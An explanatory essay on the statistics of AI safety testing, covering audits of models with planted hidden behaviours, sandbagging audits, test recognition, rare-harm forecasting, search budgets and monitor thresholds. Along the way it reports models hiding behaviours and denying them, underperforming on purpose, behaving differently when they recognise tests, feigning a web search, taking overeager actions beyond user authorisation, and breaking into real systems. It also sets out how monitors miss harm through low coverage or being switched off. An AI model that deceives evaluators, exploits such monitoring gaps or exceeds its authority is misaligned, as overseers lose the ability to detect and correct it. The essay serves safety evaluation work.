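*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 positive controls by training language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied inputs.

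If we take these rates as q₁ and assume q₀ is zero, a clean audit would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to 39% with ordinary access, or to 30% with the best tool. A clean audit would probably be weaker evidence than this, because q₀ is unlikely to be zero. All 56 models have a fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model without one. The agent also always makes ten guesses, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which guess is right.

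As with fuzzing, an average detection rate can hide a behaviour that is usually missed. With ordinary access, the agent identified a behaviour involving animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If each behaviour keeps its own detection rate, three independent runs will almost never all miss the first, but they will all miss the second 40% of the time, for an average of 20%. Using the average detection rate of 60% for both behaviours would put that chance at only 6%.

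Some tests measure both missed detections and false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepares five models, each either normal or trained to underperform deliberately on some tests, and another team has to work out which is which. To win, the second team must assign a probability of underperforming of at least 90% to every underperforming model and at most 50% to every normal one, so accusing all five fails if any of them is normal.

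A positive control needs checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models had their planted behaviour. A model passed if it showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so if a search finds nothing in one of the other six, that result may be correct.

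The way developers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in up to 87% of runs on the document-trained models. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models trained on examples.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a fault can damage a model's other abilities. Across 19 models, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A search can therefore perform better or worse on a fault planted as a control than on one that arose naturally, so a red team should use several kinds of control.

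### Test prompts that differ from real use

A clean result covers only prompts like those tested. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real users. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only 0.06 to the real questions. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts to compare them with.

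Developers can avoid much of this problem by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new OpenAI model write a new one. They counted the misbehaviour in the new answers and compared it with the misbehaviour seen after release.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories that OpenAI's usual tests also covered. Those tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted it correctly 54% of the time. But the simulation's overall forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

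The largest error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, some of which they have since fixed.

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

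### Models that recognise tests

Models can easily recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models from several companies also distinguish tests from real use well above chance.

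Those models were answering a direct question, which doesn't show that they think about being tested during the test itself, though there is some evidence that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic findings that a model's internal activity suggested it thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In the Institute's tests, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 13% to 17% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27% to 36%.

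A model that mentions a test may still behave as it normally would. Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility and then carry on with the task. But if an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, estimating q₁ from a positive control that doesn't do this will give too high a value. Suppose a campaign finds harm in 90% of controls, but the real unsafe model recognises half of the campaigns as tests. Its q₁ is then 0.45. With q₀ at 0.1, a clean campaign gives a Λ of 0.61 instead of 0.11. If an unsafe model would recognise every campaign, clean results are not evidence of safety, however many campaigns are run.

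*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message format of a real coding assistant, and on ordinary tasks the best model distinguished their simulations from real sessions only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests because their tasks were unusually sensitive. But a model's behaviour in these scenarios could still be representative if it would also treat a real task of the same kind as a possible test.

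### Are safety benchmarks worth running?

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. They say the gap exists because many tests don't measure what they claim to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, yet scored about the same on benchmarks.

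Kaur accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but says that calling them worthless is an overcorrection. In Kaur's view, a benchmark can support a definite claim about common harms, and a laboratory can calculate in advance whether its test is large enough to do so.

These positions are compatible because they mostly concern different conditions. Kaur says that a test needs enough prompts, prompts that represent real use, and results that show more than that the model has learned to pass. The likelihood ratio addresses the first condition, and the Safety Report's objections mainly concern the other two. A clean AdvBench-sized test may favour the acceptable model by 14 to 1 for a common harm, but only on prompts like those in the test. Applying that figure to real users requires separate evidence, and the 54% result for OpenAI's usual tests suggests that it can be badly wrong for them.

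### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A fixed set of prompts would have to be impossibly large to catch very rare harms, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. They can't extrapolate from a list of clean results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the harmful output, even if it never did so in the test. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts.

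Researchers have found that the logarithm of the highest probability that any one prompt produces harm often shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore give warning of a harm that would almost certainly not occur during the test.

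Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest prompts, so an unusual sample can distort the forecast. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't hold when attackers adapt to the model.

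Later methods measure small probabilities more efficiently. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the probability of harm if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harm that the original would.

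In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives extreme replies, using only the replies themselves. They run a batch of prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent about one in 10,000 of the original distribution. They tested this on extremely long or repetitive replies rather than on dangerous content. Their estimates varied considerably with how they generated prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

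*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also concentrates its samples where failures are likely. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of benchmark questions. This precision applies only to questions the benchmark can generate.

All of these methods still have to find something to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one established method often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and then estimates their probability as zero. That estimate reflects a failed search rather than a measured probability.

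## Setting the search budget

A search is worth continuing as long as the expected saving from the next unit of search exceeds its cost. To apply this rule, a team needs to:

1. Name the witness it is looking for and the unit of search, such as one run, one hour or a thousand prompts.
2. Estimate d for one unit, using positive controls or past searches for similar witnesses.
3. Put a figure on the loss from a wrong pass and the loss from a wrong refusal, in the same units as the cost of searching.
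4. After each failed unit, update the probability that a witness exists, then multiply it by d and by the loss that finding the witness would prevent. If the result is less than the cost of another unit, stop.

The team should settle the first three steps before it starts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends choosing attempt budgets in advance. It notes that the success of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

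### A worked example

A team is about to release a system that has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. Each independent test run costs 5 units and finds the flaw, if there is one, with probability 0.3. Finding it before release saves 1,000 units. The first run therefore has an expected saving of 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60 units. Each failed run makes the flaw less likely and the next run less valuable:

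| Failed runs so far | Probability of a flaw | Expected saving from the next run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 60 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 33 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 17 |
| 6 | 2.9% | 8.6 |
| 7 | 2.0% | 6.1 |
| 8 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

After eight failed runs, a ninth would cost more than its expected saving, so the team stops.

If d is really 0.05, the eight failures have lowered the probability of a flaw only from 0.20 to 0.14, which is ten times what the team believes. The estimate of d matters much more than the exact stopping point, because stopping one run too early or too late costs the team only about one unit.

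Even with the right value of d, the rule can end a search while there is still a substantial chance of a flaw. At d = 0.05, it stops after 16 failed runs, when the probability of a flaw is still 10%. At d = 0.02, the first run would save only 4 units, so the team wouldn't search at all. Stopping means only that continuing this search isn't worthwhile, and the system may still be unsafe.

A team that is unsure of d shouldn't just use an average. If it thinks 0.3 and 0.05 are equally likely, using the average of 0.175 would put the probability of a flaw at 5% after eight failures. The correct figure is 8%, because the failures are also evidence that d is low. The rule then stops the search after ten runs.

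Fuzzing teams can use a formula from Böhme to forecast, from the results so far, how many new behaviours a further batch of inputs will reveal. Applied to the first 12 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the formula predicts about 370 new paths in the next 12 hours, but AFL found only about 150.

Searchers at sea have faced the same problem with d. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then calculated a probability map of its location that took the failed searches into account (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). The next underwater search found the wreck after one week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that, judging by the maps, an earlier acoustic search had probably covered the crash site and missed the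 wreck. If Stone and colleagues had set d to 1 for that search, their map would have ruled out the right place.

### When a clean result justifies release

Once the search has stopped, the team still has to decide whether to release the system. Kaur derives a threshold for this from the two losses. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice when

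P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable),

or in other words when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the clean result, Λ. The condition is therefore

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

In the worked example, the prior odds are 0.25. If a needless delay causes a loss of 100 units, then L is 10 and the threshold is 0.4. Eight clean runs with d = 0.3 give a Λ of 0.06, assuming that an acceptable system never fails the test, so the team should release the system. With d = 0.05, the same eight runs give a Λ of 0.66. The expected loss is then 142 units for releasing the system and 86 for holding it back, so the team should hold it back.

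Kaur considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The threshold is then 0.01. Suppose an acceptable model's harm rate is half that of an unsafe one. A search that finds no harm then meets the threshold after 915 prompts if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The harm rate affects these numbers far more than the loss ratio. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the first figure only from 915 to about 1,370, while a tenfold drop in the harm rate multiplies it by ten. A regulator and a developer who disagree about L may therefore still agree on roughly how large the test should be. But if the test is limited to 100,000 prompts, no clean result can meet the regulator's threshold for harm rates below about 0.009%. Kaur argues that in that case developers should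 look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark.

### One long run or several restarts

A random search might find its witness within a minute in 30% of runs and take 100 minutes in the others. Letting every run finish takes about 70 minutes on average, while restarting after each minute cuts the average to about 3.3 minutes. But if every run needs at least 30 minutes, a search that restarts every 20 minutes will never find a witness.

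In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out a general rule for when to restart a search whose running time varies. If the searcher knows the distribution of running times, the best policy is to restart after a fixed time. Otherwise, restarting after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 and so on units of time keeps the average running time within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. These results assume that there is something to find, so the searcher still needs a rule for giving up.

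The same choice arises when testing language models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

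| Benchmark | Solved in one long run | Solved in ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
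| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Restarts helped most on questions that a model can answer in a single step. On tasks with many steps, ten runs did better than one long run only when each of the ten was long enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from restarts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run, although the test had only 12 problems.

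In such tasks, a run that needs 30 million tokens to succeed may show no results after 10 million. A tester who decides whether to stop by checking progress every million tokens would give up too early. The search should be counted in whole runs, each long enough to succeed.

### More search or a better searcher

One run with d = 0.3 reduces the chance of a miss as much as seven runs with d = 0.05, so it is worth using if it costs up to seven times as much. The difference is larger for Kaur's illustrative red-team campaign, which succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. Three independent clean campaigns meet the regulator's threshold of 0.01. Without them, meeting it would take between 915 and 92,097 prompts.

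Feedback can make a searcher better. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested one model on 15 hard programming tasks. Repeated sampling solved 80% of them with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, so the extra samples did not help. When the model could revise its answer after feedback, it did worse than repeated sampling with 1,000 tokens, solving 58%, but better with 5,000, solving 93%.

### Dividing the budget

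Bernard Koopman developed a theory of search to help the US Navy find submarines during the Second World War. One of its main results is that searchers should always look next where the chance of finding the target is highest relative to the effort required.

For example, suppose a flaw has a 15% chance of being in component A and a 5% chance of being in component B, and each run on the right component finds it with probability 0.3. The first four runs should all go to A. After four failures, A is slightly less promising than B, so the fifth run goes to B, and the runs alternate from then on. Splitting the budget equally from the start would waste runs on B, and so would a 3-to-1 split if there were only four runs.

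The same reasoning favours unequal budgets when a team has many items to check. It can give every item a short search, then use the rest of the budget on borderline items, where another run could still change the decision. Items it will refuse anyway need no more searching. But unequal budgets make comparisons unfair, because the item with the longest search has had the most chances to fail. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, notes that giving every task the same budget and setting an average budget that gives harder tasks more are different ways of using a model and can produce different scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets across a wide range.

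Whether to search for a safety witness or a violation witness depends on what the team will do if it finds neither. In the worked example, the team will release the system unless it finds a flaw, so only a violation witness can change the outcome. A robot's filter, however, rejects a move unless it finds a braking path, which is a safety witness. Finding a crash path would not change that decision.

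A software team can sometimes choose between fuzzing a program to find failures and trying to prove it correct. As the failures that matter get rarer, the team must test more inputs before a run without failures is convincing, but the effort needed for a proof doesn't depend on how often the failure would occur. For very rare failures, a proof may therefore take less work, provided someone can write down exactly what the program should do.

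### Deadlines in real-time systems

A robot's safety filter must stop searching when the robot has to act, even if further searching is still expected to be worthwhile. It raises a false alarm whenever it would have found a safe path with more time.

Suppose a filter decides ten times a second and can search for 80 of each 100 milliseconds. Its search times are exponentially distributed, so the expected remaining time is the same however long the search has already run. If a safe path always exists and the search takes 20 milliseconds on average, the filter misses the deadline in e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of decisions, which is about 11 false alarms a minute. In a crowded room where the average doubles to 40 milliseconds, it misses the deadline in 13.5% of decisions and raises about 81 false alarms a minute, roughly seven times as many.

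These false alarms will cluster, because one hard scene slows many searches in a row. One false alarm only makes the robot follow its stored fallback for a tenth of a second, but ten in a row may bring it to a halt.

Extending the deadline also makes Orzechowski and colleagues' filter reject some moves that it could have certified with a shorter one, because other traffic can travel farther in the extra time. On one road, the filter allows for traffic moving at up to 15.4 m/s. At that speed, traffic covers another 1.5 m in each extra tenth of a second, and the filter has to keep the vehicle clear of that distance too.

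It is usually better to make the search faster. The filter can try the previous step's manoeuvre first, since the scene has hardly changed. Two processors searching independently would halve the average time in this example, bringing the crowded room back to 11 false alarms a minute. Engineers should also record whether each failed search ran out of time or candidates. A faster computer helps if the search ran out of time, but if it ran out of candidates, it needs to cover more manoeuvres.

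When a first search fails with time to spare, a second is often worthwhile. In the earlier example, 99% of moves have a safe path and the search finds it nine times in ten, so a path still exists in 91% of failures. A second, independent search would find a path in 82% of the failed cases, or fewer if both searches missed the same narrow gaps.

### How success rises with the budget in AI evaluations

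In tests for dangerous capabilities, the proof is usually a successful run. Completing a simulated cyberattack shows that a model can do so, but a model that fails may only have run out of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt, run alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so the main expense comes from repeating many tasks.

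A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the longest cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

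Larger budgets help much less on other tasks. McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well beyond the usual level and averaged the gains across six models. The solve rate rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. The usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are already large, at up to 7.3 million and 16 million tokens respectively. HealthBench also gained 0.3 points, although its usual budget is only 16,000 tokens.

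The effect of a larger budget varies even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised success on a benchmark of offensive tasks but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* observed no plateau as budgets grew, while MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found one for models from every release period it examined. A tester therefore has to look for a plateau on the task being tested rather than assume that one found on another benchmark applies.

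McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is about 0.3 points for the last doubling, which a small test can't measure reliably. A flat curve may also mean that the model is stuck. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. More tokens would not have helped those runs, but a different prompt or better tools might have.

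AISI and Irregular suggest another method, which is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). This cost is high for small budgets, which produce few successes, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. That budget suits someone who wants to solve tasks at the lowest average cost. A safety tester may need a larger one, because the successes that come late can be the dangerous ones, and finding one may be worth far more than the average cost of a success.

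### Matching the budget to users and attackers

Some researchers think safety tests should allow as much computation as a serious attacker could buy. Slides from the Stanford course CS224R (2026) put the usual cost of a safety evaluation below $100 and say a state could easily spend $10 million. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, says testers should be at least as able as relevant misusers to draw out a model's capabilities, and should at least match the tools and set-up expected in ordinary use. It also calls for enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs.

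An attacker with $10 million can make a million runs at $10 each, which gives a 63% chance of eliciting a behaviour that appears in one run in a million. A tester who makes 100 runs has a 0.01% chance of seeing the same behaviour.

Ordinary use can also exceed a test's budget. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) describes a benchmark whose machine-learning tasks would each take a person a few hours, at a labour cost of hundreds of dollars, while the AI agents spend at most a few dollars per run. A company using an agent to replace that labour could afford to spend much more.

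Testers have good reasons not to match the richest attacker's budget in every test. Few could spend $10 million on each of many possible harms. Tests with small budgets are also useful because they show what people with little money could do. And with a large enough budget, a red team may elicit some harm from nearly every model, so its results no longer help distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

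Large budgets can also make a test too easy. METR cites an AISI evaluation that needed a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep success rates low enough to calculate a time horizon. AISI reports that even under that cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite. The budget can change how agents rank as well. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets, but other agents overtook it as budgets grew.

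Extrapolating from cheaper runs would avoid much of the expense, and AISI is developing ways to do it. But the success rate can't keep rising by the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If that trend continued, the model would reach 100% at about 400 billion tokens, or roughly $80,000 a run. The curve has to flatten before then, and the cheaper runs don't show at what budget it will.

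An attacker's money also matters less when the attacker can't tell which attempts have worked. Software can check a million attempted break-ins automatically, but someone with a million recipes for a poison would have to test them in a laboratory or find an expert to judge them. So the case for matching a rich attacker's computing budget is strongest for cyberattacks and other tasks where success is easy to verify. For other tasks, it is more important to match the attacker's expertise. Either way, the budget will need regular review, because falling token prices let an attacker buy more attempts each year with the same money.

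## Setting alarm thresholds for automated monitors

An automated monitor scores each conversation or action for how likely it is to be harmful, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but causes more false alarms. Unlike a sound witness check, a monitor provides no proof either way, so someone has to review a case to find out whether the monitor classified it correctly.

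*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The part that uses the least computation is a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers the model has already computed for each token by learned weights and adds up the results. It needs roughly a twenty-thousandth of the computation of a small separate classifier. A reply may have hundreds of tokens, and one high score is enough to stop it, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens before comparing them with the threshold.

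### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose ten in a million sessions with an AI system are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones raises nine true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 560 is true.

The monitor is still informative. An alarm multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 0.9/0.005, or 180, but those odds start at about 1 in 100,000. If 1% of sessions were harmful, 65% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. It might therefore work well on accounts already under suspicion, but it would be a poor basis for banning users automatically.

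The harmful session that the monitor misses is one of about 995,000 that raise no alarm. A random check of 1,000 of these has about a 0.1% chance of including it, so auditing them won't reveal the detection rate. Measuring that rate requires sessions already known to be harmful, such as a red team's positive controls.

If the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width, the effect of moving this monitor's threshold is easy to calculate:

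| Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms per million sessions | Harmful sessions caught, out of ten | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005% | 50 | 4.9 | |
| 0.05% | 500 | 7.1 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 9.0 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 9.9 | 52,000 |

Accepting 5,000 false alarms instead of 500 is worthwhile if missing a harmful session is at least 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of a session that helps someone make a weapon, but almost certainly not of one that produces an offensive joke. Real scores may not follow bell curves this far from the average, so a team should build the table from its own labelled cases.

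The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Stopping a user's work is much more disruptive than saving a transcript for someone to read later, so a system may need a lower threshold for saving transcripts than for blocking.

### Adding a second stage

A second monitor can recheck the sessions that the first one flags. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful sessions, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones and makes its errors independently of the first. About 250 false alarms and eight true ones remain, so about one alarm in 32 is true. If a person needs five minutes per alarm, review time falls from 417 hours to about 22. The second monitor can be slow and expensive because it reads only 0.5% of the sessions.

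Much of this gain disappears if both monitors tend to flag the same harmless sessions. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their false alarms, about 1,800 false alarms remain instead of 250. The second monitor would flag 5% of all harmless sessions, but it flags 36% of those that reach it, because the first monitor passes on the sessions that are more likely to trigger both.

Correlated misses, on the other hand, help in this two-stage arrangement. A harmful session escapes if either monitor passes it, so fewer escape when both monitors miss the same ones. If the misses overlap completely, the two stages together catch nine harmful sessions instead of eight. Correlated misses reduce detection when monitors run side by side and either can raise the alarm. Two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful sessions together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but only 90% if they miss the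 same sessions.

Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on red-teaming conversations. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

### Error rates of misuse classifiers

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an Anthropic system that runs a probe on every exchange, sends suspicious ones to a classifier, and then decides whether to refuse using a weighted average of both scores. When Cunningham and colleagues tested it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. The first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, refused 0.38% of production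 traffic and added 23% to the computing cost. The newer paper puts its system's added cost at about 1%.

Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% does not come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%:

| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team queries |
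| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system refuses slightly more queries than the previous two designs, but it uses far less compute and red teams found fewer weaknesses in it.

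The 0.05% is a share of all queries, harmful or not, so there were at most 500 false alarms per million queries. It doesn't measure how many harmful queries got through. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but that measures how hard the system is to defeat rather than the share of harmful queries it catches. In a separate test on about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the attack success rate against the probe alone was about 1.4% when the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset.

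Some users can also face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If the average refusal rate is 0.05%, and laboratory biology accounts for 0.5% of queries but half of all refusals, then 5% of laboratory biology queries are refused, a hundred times the average.

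### Error rates of monitors for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run, instead of asking the user to approve each one. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates on three sets of actions:

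| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised (for example, deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up). Anthropic measured the two stages together, so these rates already include any correlation between them. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

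An outside test on ambiguous tasks produced much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The results were worse partly because auto mode allows some actions, such as editing files inside the project, without consulting the classifier. But even among the types of action the classifier does check, it missed 70%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Ambiguous instructions make that error more likely, so a team that gives vague instructions should expect more than 17% of overeager actions to get through.

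Error rates are also much lower per action than per session. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and these errors are independent, a session with 100 harmless checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false alarms alone would produce the same figure if sessions averaged about 26 checked actions.

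### When a monitor stays silent

A monitor's chance of catching harm depends on how much traffic it reads. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's monitors of internal traffic read all the reasoning output from common agent set-ups, 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, and 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools. A monitor that catches 90% of the harm it reads would have a 22.5% chance of catching a single incident at 25% coverage, and a 0.18% chance at 0.2% coverage. Low coverage is better suited to finding repeated behaviour. Even at 0.2%, the monitor would have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour at least once if it occurred about 1,700 times.

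A monitor that raises no alarms may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology safeguards. The unfiltered traffic came from about 50,000 people working for a feedback vendor and carried an "internal use" flag that switched the classifiers off, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An operator who counted only alarms would have seen nothing wrong, so it is worth sending known test cases through every route that traffic can take.

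In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

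The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. If a scan catches each incident independently with probability d, it finds all four with probability d⁴, so this result shows only that d is at least 47%, at 95% confidence. Even that bound may be too high, because Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like when it ran the scan.

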